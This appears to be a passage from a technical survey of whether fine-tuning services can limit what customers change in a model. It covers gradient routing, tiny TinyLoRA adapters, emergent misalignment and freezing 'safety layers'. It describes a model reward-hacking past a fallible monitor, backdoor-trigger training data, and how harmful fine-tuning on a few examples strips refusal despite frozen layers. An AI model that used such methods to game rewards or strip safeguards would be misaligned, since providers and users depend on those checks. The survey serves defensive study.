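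Ordinary training does not seem to arrange models this way. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested four methods that try to locate a piece of knowledge before deleting it. None clearly did better than untargeted edits. In one test, on facts about film directors, deleting the located parts lowered accuracy from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before it began to damage neighboring facts. An untargeted method lowered accuracy by about 0.70, but they did not check its side effects after a drop that large. They suggest that training scatters related concepts across shared weights.

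Earlier studies described in *LACUNA* (2026) also found that targeting the weights where knowledge seemed to be located did not explain whether an edit succeeded. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so each weight serves several purposes. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) argues that changes to selected weights will therefore affect other behavior.

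A developer can instead choose where in the model something is learned during training. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced a method that multiplies gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight, by a mask that depends on the training example. The example changes the weights as usual where the mask is 1 and has no effect on them where it is 0. The whole network still helps compute the answer.

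In their simplest test, a small network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A decoder that saw only the second half could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

The separation was less clean in a language model with 0.7 billion weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on biology texts and even more, by 1.94, on ordinary web text. To repair the damage to the rest of the model, they trained it briefly on web text, then retrained it on two biology examples. After that, the loss was still 0.18 above its starting point on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text.

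Later versions separate functions better. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge ends up outside its assigned part of the model. They trained a model of 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories and reserved a small part of each layer for Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% had leaked. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

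They also removed biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost performance took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, as many as for a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. When biology was removed with a standard method of editing a finished model, 13 million tokens were enough to restore it.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion weights with a removable module for each of several subjects. They scored performance as the share of ordinary training needed to reach the same level. In a small test on children's stories, topics whose module was switched on scored 0.95 on average. One topic still scored 0.61 with its module off, close to the 0.65 scored by a separate model that had never seen the topic. Much of a model's skill at any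 subject is general skill with language, which removing a module cannot take away. In a larger test on technical subjects with half the labels missing, removed subjects scored 0.60, compared with 0.85 when the labeled texts were left out of training.

These models all had to be trained from scratch, but a customization service starts with a finished one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word. The researchers added eight experts per layer and trained the models further to move hazardous knowledge into them. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts lowered the score on a test of hazardous biology from 80.8% to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. The score on a broad knowledge test fell from 80.1%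 to 77.2%.

Moving the knowledge did not produce this result by itself. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, apparently because most of the knowledge had stayed in the shared weights. A conventional edit of the remaining weights then lowered it to 29.6%. A long fine-tuning run on general instructions brought the score back up to 55.0%, compared with 82.0% for a model that had received only the conventional edit. Jin and colleagues ran this fine-tuning with the extra experts attached and removed them afterwards. A hosted service could do the same, but the publisher of an open-weight model could not make its users do so.

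The version closest to a customization interface comes from Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They froze a finished model, Qwen3-8B, and trained two adapters on top of it, one to keep and one to throw away. The model solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code and had three ways to cheat for full reward. An automatic monitor recognized only one of them.

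When Ward and colleagues penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to another kind, which it used on about 26% of attempts. With routing, examples that the monitor flagged changed only the disposable adapter. After the researchers removed that adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. Without routing, two adapters trained the same way left cheating at about 22%. Ward and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the disposable adapter does not pick up the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses, and that useful skills can end up in the wrong adapter.

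Training can therefore make the location of a function meaningful, at least for models of this size and for broad subjects. Cloud and colleagues connect this to least privilege and propose removing dangerous abilities that a deployment does not need. However, the protection comes from removing a module, and a module that stays in place writes to the same stream as everything else. Letting a customer train only one well-separated module, such as one for a rare programming language, therefore does not bound the customer's authority. Routing in the original training does not stop the retrained module from changing how the model handles other requests.

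### Is the optimizer a confused deputy?

The optimizer is the part of the training software that turns gradients into weight changes. In some ways it resembles the Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing file. The optimizer has the provider's access to the weights, which the customer lacks, and uses it on the customer's behalf. The customer's training file specifies the answers the model should give but not which weights should change.

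Full fine-tuning is like the Unix command cp, which can access all the user's files. The optimizer can change any weight if doing so lowers the loss, including weights that refusal depends on, even when the customer never asked for that change.

The comparison does not extend to the remedy. Hardy's solution, a capability attached to each request, works because the billing information had its own file. An ordinary model does not store refusal in a separate place. A provider can give the optimizer access to a single adapter, much as the shell gives cat two open files. But even if every write goes to that adapter, refusal can still weaken, because the adapter's output enters the residual stream.

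"Confused" is also the wrong word when a customer deliberately trains on harmful examples. The optimizer only lowers the loss, which in this case is exactly what the customer requested. Tracking whose access it is using would not change the result.

Gradient routing is the closest to Hardy's remedy because each training example comes with a label specifying which weights it may change. In Ward and colleagues' version, a fallible monitor assigns these labels, and any cheating it misses can change both adapters.

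## Does a smaller adapter limit what a customer can do?

Adapter size is the easiest limit to enforce, because the provider's software can count the trainable parameters before a job starts. If smaller adapters could do less harm, a provider could apply a simple form of least privilege by giving each customer the smallest adapter that works for the task. Whether this would work depends on how much a very small adapter can still change the model.

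Ordinary LoRA cannot shrink very far, because every matrix it adapts needs its own pair of smaller matrices, A and B. Even at rank 1, it trains about 3 million parameters for Meta's Llama 3 8B. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, which can train as few as one parameter.

### How TinyLoRA works

TinyLoRA starts from a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts, the singular value decomposition. Each part has an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The method keeps only the r strongest parts of a frozen weight matrix W:

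W ≈ UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are the r input directions, the columns of U are the r output directions, and Σ contains the r strengths. TinyLoRA then adds this change to W:

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed r × r matrix of random numbers. Training adjusts only v₁ to vᵤ.

Multiplying an input x by Vᵀ gives r numbers, which measure how far x points along each of the r input directions. The matrix in brackets then mixes these numbers, Σ scales them, and U converts them into a change in the layer's output. Training controls only the mixing. Morris and colleagues set r to 2 in their main experiments, so their mixing matrix has only four entries.

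Many matrices can share the same trained numbers. If every adapted matrix shares a single number v₁, changing v₁ moves all of them at once, each in its own fixed random direction, and setting v₁ to zero gives the original model.

TinyLoRA restricts the change to a model's weights much more tightly than low rank alone does. Even in a rank-1 LoRA adapter, training determines the direction of the change. In TinyLoRA, the original weights and a random draw fix the possible changes in advance, and training sets only how much of each to apply.

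### What 13 numbers achieved

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The model made four attempts at each problem and received a reward for each correct answer. When they trained only 13 numbers, the model solved 91% of the test problems. Each number took 16 bits, so the whole update was 26 bytes. With 120 numbers, it solved 95%. Training a single number raised the original model's score by about 4 points.

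The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Morris and colleagues give 76% for the untrained model in this experiment but 88.2% in their table of harder tests, a figure they took from an earlier study. Training 13 numbers therefore adds about 15 points over the first baseline and less than 4 over the second.

The harder tests left more room for improvement. For these, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 more difficult problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

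| Test | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All 7.6 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight, and training 196 numbers produced 87% of it. The first and last columns come from the earlier study, so differences in testing may explain part of the gaps.

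Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, did much worse at this size. On GSM8K it reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Overall, it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because supervised training teaches the model to reproduce every detail of a written solution, including its wording and layout. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is whether each attempt was right, which is at most one bit.

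### An independent test

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models in *How Low Can You Go* and found that its success depended heavily on the model. With at most four trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised the base Qwen2.5-7B model's MATH-500 score by up to 6.9 points. Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points. The instruction-tuned Qwen model that Morris and colleagues had used gained almost nothing with an adapter this small. Morris and colleagues had also found Llama less responsive than Qwen, and they mention that Qwen may originally have been trained on similar problems.

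Their results also suggest that, in one case, the adapter mostly made the model more consistent at something it could already do. A language model can pick each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, or always pick the most probable word. With random picks, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.9% of GSM8K problems, and training 256 numbers raised this by 15.6 points. When it always picked the most probable word, the base model already solved 88.0%, and the same training added only 0.2 points.

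An adapter with two numbers raised the GSM8K score of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.3 points. Part of the gain came from stopping a fault that made the model repeat itself until it ran out of space.

Kulkarni and colleagues found those two numbers without using gradients. Their software tried different settings, counted the correct answers and used the results to choose what to try next. When adjusting up to four numbers, it needed about 2,000 answers on average to beat the final score of reinforcement learning, which used about 101,000. A provider that offered no training and let customers adjust only a few numbers would therefore still give them an effective way to optimize the model.

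### Selecting abilities and storing facts

Researchers distinguish between eliciting an ability, which means bringing out something the model can already do, and teaching it a new one. *Excess description length* is a measure of how much a model learns that applies beyond its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it as

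Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final model's average loss on new examples)

where the sum runs over the training examples and the loss is in bits. Suppose three examples have losses of 10, 4 and 2 bits when the model first sees them, and the final model averages 2 bits on new examples. The excess is 8 + 2 + 0 = 10 bits.

A few bits can be enough to select among existing abilities. If a model has 1,024 possible rules for answering and one example fits only one of them, that example removes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", which can be correctly answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of response the user wants, and the model can already produce it.

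Experiments support the distinction between eliciting an ability and teaching one. *Bits That Count* (2026) found that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

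A size limit does restrict how many new facts an adapter can store. A list of 1,000 random ten-digit phone numbers contains about 33,000 bits, roughly 160 times the 208 bits that the 13-number adapter can hold, so no training method can fit the list into it. The limit applies only to the adapter, so the customer could still paste the list into a prompt.

The adapters that providers usually offer are far too large for this limit to matter much. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimated in *Physics of Language Models* that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. If adapters store facts at the same rate, a rank-1 adapter with 3 million weights could hold about 180,000 of those phone numbers.

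A fixed cap on adapter size also limits customers less as models grow. Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar pattern for supervised training. Training on 29 worked solutions from a stronger model brought out substantial reasoning ability in a 32-billion-parameter model, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. A rank-1 adapter also produced large gains in the 32-billion-parameter model.

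### Emergent misalignment

For a provider, the more worrying possibility is that a small adapter selects harmful behavior. In 2025, Betley et al. described emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one subject behaves harmfully across many. They trained a model to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later that year, Turner et al. and Soligo et al. found that a rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the effect.

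Cao and colleagues induced the same behavior with steering vectors and found that the subject of the bad examples mattered little. They made vectors from models tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The vectors from all four made Qwen3.5-27B give more harmful answers on two public safety tests, counting only answers that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent. Much of the effect remained when they reduced the vectors to a few directions.

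One explanation is that the original model can already behave harmfully, and the training only makes this more likely. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* Using a model's internal states from before fine-tuning, they could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This correlation does not prove that the harmful behavior was already there.

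The effect is also less stable than the first reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow training can cause it, both with a single adapter and with adapters throughout the model. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but this quick reversal depended largely on the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

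These results do not show that 13 numbers could do the same. A rank-1 adapter has far more trained numbers, and training can choose its direction. Morris, Kulkarni and their colleagues tested TinyLoRA only on mathematics, not on refusal. A chat model can already both refuse and comply, so in principle switching between them takes very little information. But TinyLoRA's few fixed directions may not include a useful one, which could also be why Llama gained so little in mathematics. That would protect a particular model by luck, and another random draw of directions might not protect it.

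### What mathematics guarantees about small adapters

Small adapters do have one provable advantage. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that a model with a sufficiently small adapter will perform nearly as well on new problems as on its training problems. For a task where each answer is right or wrong, the guarantee is

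accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

Here C is the size of the compressed adapter in bits, m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers sampled for each problem, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The guarantee works because there are few small adapters, so it is unlikely that one of them does well on the training problems by luck.

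To get adapters small enough, Zhu and colleagues first trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-4B. They then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it and rounded each trained number to one of five values. The resulting adapters were 3,426 to 7,987 bits in size and kept 84% to 97% of the larger adapter's performance in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

For mathematics, C was 7,726 bits and m was 456,285 problems. With 64 answers per problem and δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts 8.6 percentage points. Measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems subtracts about 2 more points. For an ordinary LoRA adapter, C is so large that the formula gives no guarantee.

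The guarantee has two gaps as a security measure. It covers only new problems drawn from the same source as the training problems, so a provider can't use it to predict how a model tuned on mathematics will respond to a request for help with a crime. It also covers only performance on the chosen reward. If a customer rewarded harmful answers, a small adapter could make that training more reliable, because the same formula would guarantee that the model also gives harmful answers to new requests of the same kind.

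The formula also does not limit the search that produced the adapter. Zhu and colleagues used the rank-64 adapter to find good solutions and then compressed what it had learned, so the small size of the final file is a poor guide to how much training went into it.

### Forgetting, removal and inspection

Supporters of small adapters can point to three practical advantages. The first is less forgetting, meaning that the model keeps more of the abilities it had before. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four adapters on the three subjects it wasn't trained on. In nine of the twelve combinations, the accuracy they could guarantee was above the original model's measured accuracy, and in the worst case it was 4 points below. The largest improvement was 25.9 points in general knowledge after training on mathematics. These results are good for customers, but they also show that a very small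 adapter can change behavior well outside its task.

A small adapter can also make a model worse at some tasks. In Kulkarni and colleagues' tests, training one number in DeepSeek-Math-7B raised its GSM8K score by 2.7 points but lowered its score on AMC 2023, a small set of competition problems, from 15.0% to 7.8%. Small adapters can also affect refusal, which is separate from other abilities. LoRA training on harmless instruction data weakened refusal in the experiments described earlier, and *CSULoRA* (2026) warns that small low-rank updates can substantially change it.

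A provider can remove a LoRA adapter of any rank exactly, so this advantage does not depend on the adapter's size.

A smaller adapter gives the provider less to inspect, but from reading 13 numbers the provider learns only how much of each random change training applied, not how those changes affect the model's answers. The provider might still look for patterns that harmful adapters share, an approach that *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) explores. However, *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment leaves a stable internal signature.

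If adapters were small enough, a provider could test every possible one instead of inspecting them. An adapter with a single trained number that could take only five values would have five possible versions, and the provider could run its full set of safety tests on each before offering any of them. With 13 such numbers there would be 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion, versions, which is too many to test thoroughly. Customers of the five-version service would in effect be choosing among five preset models. Judging by Kulkarni and colleagues' results in mathematics, those choices would offer little to customers of Llama, Mistral or DeepSeek models.

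## Does freezing layers protect the behavior found in them?

Freezing layers restricts which parts of a model a customer can train, whereas a small adapter restricts how many parameters they can train. If researchers can find the layers that make a model refuse, a provider could freeze them and let customers train the rest. This does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing, because the frozen and trained layers share a channel, so researchers have to measure experimentally how much protection freezing gives.

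### The search for safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) made the most direct proposal of this kind in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They examined four chat models and reported that a few consecutive middle layers in each are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones.

Baek describes how Li and colleagues found these layers in seminar slides also titled *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They gave each model pairs of requests and compared the internal states at the end of the two requests, layer by layer. In the middle layers, a clear gap opened between pairs of normal requests and pairs with one normal and one malicious request. The pretrained versions of the models, which had no safety training, did not show this gap, so safety training probably created it. Li and colleagues could not check this for Phi-3, whose pretrained version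 is not public.

Li and colleagues found the exact boundaries using over-rejection, a side effect of safety training in which models sometimes refuse harmless requests that contain a dangerous-sounding word, such as "How to kill the process?" They multiplied the weights in a band of layers by a factor above 1 and measured how often the model refused such requests, then widened the band one layer at a time. Adding a layer that matters for safety increased the refusals, while adding an unrelated layer weakened the effect. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, this gave a band from layer 6 to layer 12.

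Li and colleagues' defense, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), trains the whole model except the safety layers. It sets the gradients in those layers to zero so their weights don't change. Baek reports that Li and colleagues tested it on several kinds of data, including ordinary instructions, data that plants a hidden trigger, and openly harmful data. Models tuned this way gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned models and did about as well on their tasks. Baek also notes some weaknesses, including the small number of models and a private dataset of only 721 items.

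Studies of units smaller than layers have located safety elsewhere. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found it in less than 1% of a model's parameters, mostly in the attention layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two safety-trained models with counterparts that lacked the training, and its results point instead to feed-forward blocks and the middle of the network. The *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* holds that a few essential components are enough to establish a model's safety guardrails. These studies agree that a small part of the model matters a great deal for safety, but each would lead a provider to freeze a different part.

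### Freezing individual weights

An early warning came from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored each weight w in Llama-2-7B-chat with

score = |w × ∂loss/∂w|

which estimates how much the loss would change if w became zero. They calculated the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary answers. A weight counted as safety-critical if it had a high score on refusals but not on ordinary answers.

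After Wei and colleagues deleted these weights, which made up less than 3% of the total, the model refused almost no harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. By this test, they had found the weights that refusal depends on.

Freezing the weights with the highest safety scores protected refusal much less. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless Alpaca examples and counted how many harmful requests it answered without a standard refusal phrase. After 10 examples, it answered 53% of the requests when no weights were frozen, 34% when 48% of the weights were frozen, and 23% when 67% were frozen. After 100 examples, freezing 67% of the weights lowered the rate only from 94% to 89%. These rates are much higher than the 16% that Qi and colleagues measured after training on Alpaca, perhaps partly because Wei and colleagues counted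 any answer without a refusal phrase.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. They tested only one model, and scattered weights rather than whole layers, so their results don't rule out SPPFT's approach.

### A test with harmful examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whole layers against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and plans around it. They trained each of six chat models from four families on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with three random seeds per setting.

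They first located the damage in models trained without frozen layers by running the original and the damaged model side by side on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's internal state with the original's, both for the request and for every word of the answer. If the damaged model then refused, its layers above that one could still turn the original's state into a refusal.

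Refusal came back abruptly as Lee and colleagues replaced the state at higher layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, after training on 100 examples, replacing the state at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful requests, while replacing it at layer 15 restored refusal on 77% to 91%. They call the point where refusal reaches half its maximum the transition depth.

They then froze every layer up to about that depth (18 of 32 for Llama) and repeated the training in the layers above. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of the model, to separate the effect of the layers' position from the effect of training fewer weights.

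Lee and colleagues measured two outcomes. Refusal is the share of harmful requests that the model declined in recognizable words and fluent text. They also used Llama Guard, a model from Meta that rates answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows the results for 100 harmful examples, in percent, with ranges over the three seeds:

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before training | Refusal after, layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, layers frozen | Unsafe, control |
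|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

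All six models stopped refusing, but freezing layers made their answers less harmful. Llama Guard rated fewer answers unsafe for every model, and the control produced little of this improvement.

The two measures give different results because some answers neither refuse nor help. Such answers rose from 7% to 30% when the layers were frozen, and two-thirds of them contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when Lee and colleagues asked Llama with frozen layers for a program to steal a company's data, it repeated the request and added that this was highly illegal and unethical. A provider that cares about what users can do with the answers should count this as partial protection. The protection is small on Llama, where about nine answers in ten were still unsafe, and much larger on OLMo-2-13B.

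### A retest of the published safety layers

Freezing from the first layer upward is not quite what Li and colleagues proposed, since SPPFT freezes a band in the middle and uses full fine-tuning instead of an adapter. Lee and colleagues therefore also tested the published bands with full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The table shows refusal in percent:

| Model | Frozen layers | Before training | Nothing frozen | Published band frozen | Equally wide band frozen higher up |
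|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 99–100 | 1–13 | 0–10 | 5–14 |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 93–97 | 1–9 | 12–19 | 4–15 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 11–15 | 99–100 | 1 | 1–5 | 0–3 |

The published bands gave almost no protection, and none of them clearly did better than a band chosen only for its width.

This conflicts with the good results Li and colleagues reported. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, saying the original tests used only hidden-trigger and ordinary instruction data. However, Baek's slides list harmful data among the original tests. If Baek is right, differences in the amount of harmful data or in how harm was measured may explain the gap. Either way, a provider can't rely on these bands when customers choose the training data.

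### Where the damage went

Lee and colleagues repeated their search for the transition depth in models trained with frozen layers. Any transition has to lie above the frozen layers, because they are identical in the original and the damaged model, so replacing the state there changes nothing. How far above them the transition lies is more informative.

The Llama experiments tested five freeze boundaries. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the transition at layer 15, where it had been without a freeze. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the transition moved to layer 27 or 28, about ten layers above the boundary. With layers 0 to 23 frozen, it was around layer 29 or 30.

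The other models showed smaller shifts. The transition was two layers above the boundary in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, two or three in OLMo-2-13B, four in Yi and four to nine in Qwen. Llama is therefore the clearest case of damage moving to a distant part of the model, and the only model on which Lee and colleagues tested the full series of boundaries.

Freezing more layers might leave too few trainable ones for the damage to shift into. Lee and colleagues tested this by training only the last one or two layers. Refusal rates still fell to between 0% and 13% in Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi, but the freeze worked much better in the two OLMo models. OLMo-2-7B refused 33% to 50% of harmful requests with two trainable layers and 66% to 73% with one. OLMo-2-13B refused 71% to 78% with two and 90% to 96% with one, and Llama Guard rated none of its answers unsafe when only one layer was trainable.

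Low refusal rates did not always mean harmful answers here either. With one trainable layer, Qwen refused only 7% to 10% of requests, but Llama Guard rated at most 3% of its answers unsafe. It rated 45% to 62% of Llama's answers unsafe. Before relying on limiting training to one layer, a provider would have to test each model and find out how much useful training that layer allows.

Which layers remain trainable also matters. When Lee and colleagues left only the first four layers trainable, refusal rates fell to 32% or less in all six models, and Llama Guard classified 50% to 95% of the answers as unsafe. Freezing only a model's middle layers leaves those early layers trainable.

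### When freezing worked

With fewer harmful examples, the same freeze did protect some models. When nothing was frozen, five examples reduced Llama's refusal rate to between 0% and 5%. With 18 layers frozen, it still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with 16% to 24% in the control. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed at 25.

With the freeze, OLMo-2-7B kept 95% to 98% refusal at 25 examples, compared with 10% to 18% without it. Tulu kept 21% to 52% and Qwen 33% to 60% with the same number of examples. The results for the other two models provide little evidence about the choice of layers, because in Yi the control worked nearly as well as the freeze, and OLMo-2-13B kept refusing after five or ten examples even with nothing frozen.

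A customer is more likely to have a few bad examples in an otherwise legitimate file. Lee and colleagues imitated this on Llama with files of 100 examples, of which a set share was harmful. The figures are again percentages:

| Harmful share of the file | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, 18 layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10 | 74–92 | 78–94 | 8–16 |
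| 15% | 0–2 | 8–14 | 82–98 | 42–66 |
| 35% | 0–2 | 0–4 | 98–100 | 64–86 |

At 5%, the freeze preserved most of the model's refusal, and the model learned the customer's legitimate task almost as well as it did without the freeze. Lee and colleagues measured this learning by the model's loss on new examples, where lower is better. The loss fell from 1.94 before training to 1.52–1.56 with the freeze and 1.44–1.53 without it. Refusal in the control was only 2% to 6%, so the protection depended on which layers were frozen, not just how many.

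### Do safety and usefulness use separate directions?

Freezing whole layers may be too crude. A layer can change in many directions, and perhaps only some of them affect safety. If so, a provider could block changes in those directions and allow the others.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. For each model, they subtracted the weights before alignment (the training that makes a model helpful and safe) from the weights after it, then used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of this change. If those directions were responsible for safety, harmful training should depend on them more than useful training does.

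Researchers fine-tuned models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the main alignment directions. The part kept from the mathematics update improved accuracy more than an equally large part along random directions, and the part kept from the harmful update likewise increased harm more. The alignment directions therefore seem to be ones where any change to the weights has a large effect on behavior.

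Next, Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 74% to 81% and its average harm score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. They then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions, which reduced both the harm and the gain in mathematics. Removing this part lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harm at a similar rate.

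They also compared the main directions of different updates, using

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m)

The k columns of Q are the main directions of one update, and the m columns of R are those of the other. ‖QᵀR‖² is the sum of the squared entries of QᵀR. The overlap is 0 if every direction in Q is at right angles to every direction in R, and 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the space spanned by the larger one. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had a distinct region, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap highly, because both change safety, though in opposite directions.

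Ponkshe and colleagues repeated their weight tests one layer at a time and found no layer in which safety was separate from general learning. Their method can detect only linear directions, so it doesn't rule out a nonlinear separation. But a provider that wants to block safety-related changes needs a rule its software can apply, and the simplest kind of rule would block useful learning too.

### Why a behavior can be found but not defended

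The search for the transition depth is a way to find out what went wrong in one damaged model, but a freeze has to protect the behavior against every update that training could still make.

A model with two parts shows the difference. Let the lower layers add a to a refusal score and the upper layers add b, and suppose the model refuses whenever a + b is above zero:

| | a | b | a + b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
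| Original model | 4 | 0 | 4 | refuses |
| After harmful training of both parts | −2 | −1 | −3 | complies |
| Same model with a restored | 4 | −1 | 3 | refuses |
| After harmful training with a frozen | 4 | −5 | −1 | complies |

The third row correctly locates the damage in a. It gives no information about how far training could push b if a were unavailable.

Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama. Training without a freeze also changed the upper layers, but refusal returned when they restored the state at layer 15, so the upper-layer changes alone were too weak to remove refusal. As they froze more layers, the total size of the update fell to 55% of its size without a freeze, but the average update per trainable matrix rose to 157%.

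The signal for refusal also has to pass through every later layer before it affects the answer. In the original models, Lee and colleagues could eliminate refusal by removing one direction from the output of the final layer alone. Protecting only the layers where the signal forms therefore leaves many later layers where training can cancel it.

Like Cao and colleagues, they also found that a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the damaged models. But it did almost as well in three base models that had never received safety training, where it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 95% to 98% in the safety-trained versions. The ability to recognize harmful requests seems to come mostly from pretraining, so its survival after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the refusal mechanism has survived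 too.

### Accidents and deliberate attacks

Freezing layers can help against accidents, because a careless customer, unlike an attacker, does not choose how many harmful examples are in the file. But an attacker needs little skill to get around the freeze. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the attacker ran the same kind of training on the layers that remained open, and the optimizer found the changes that removed refusal.

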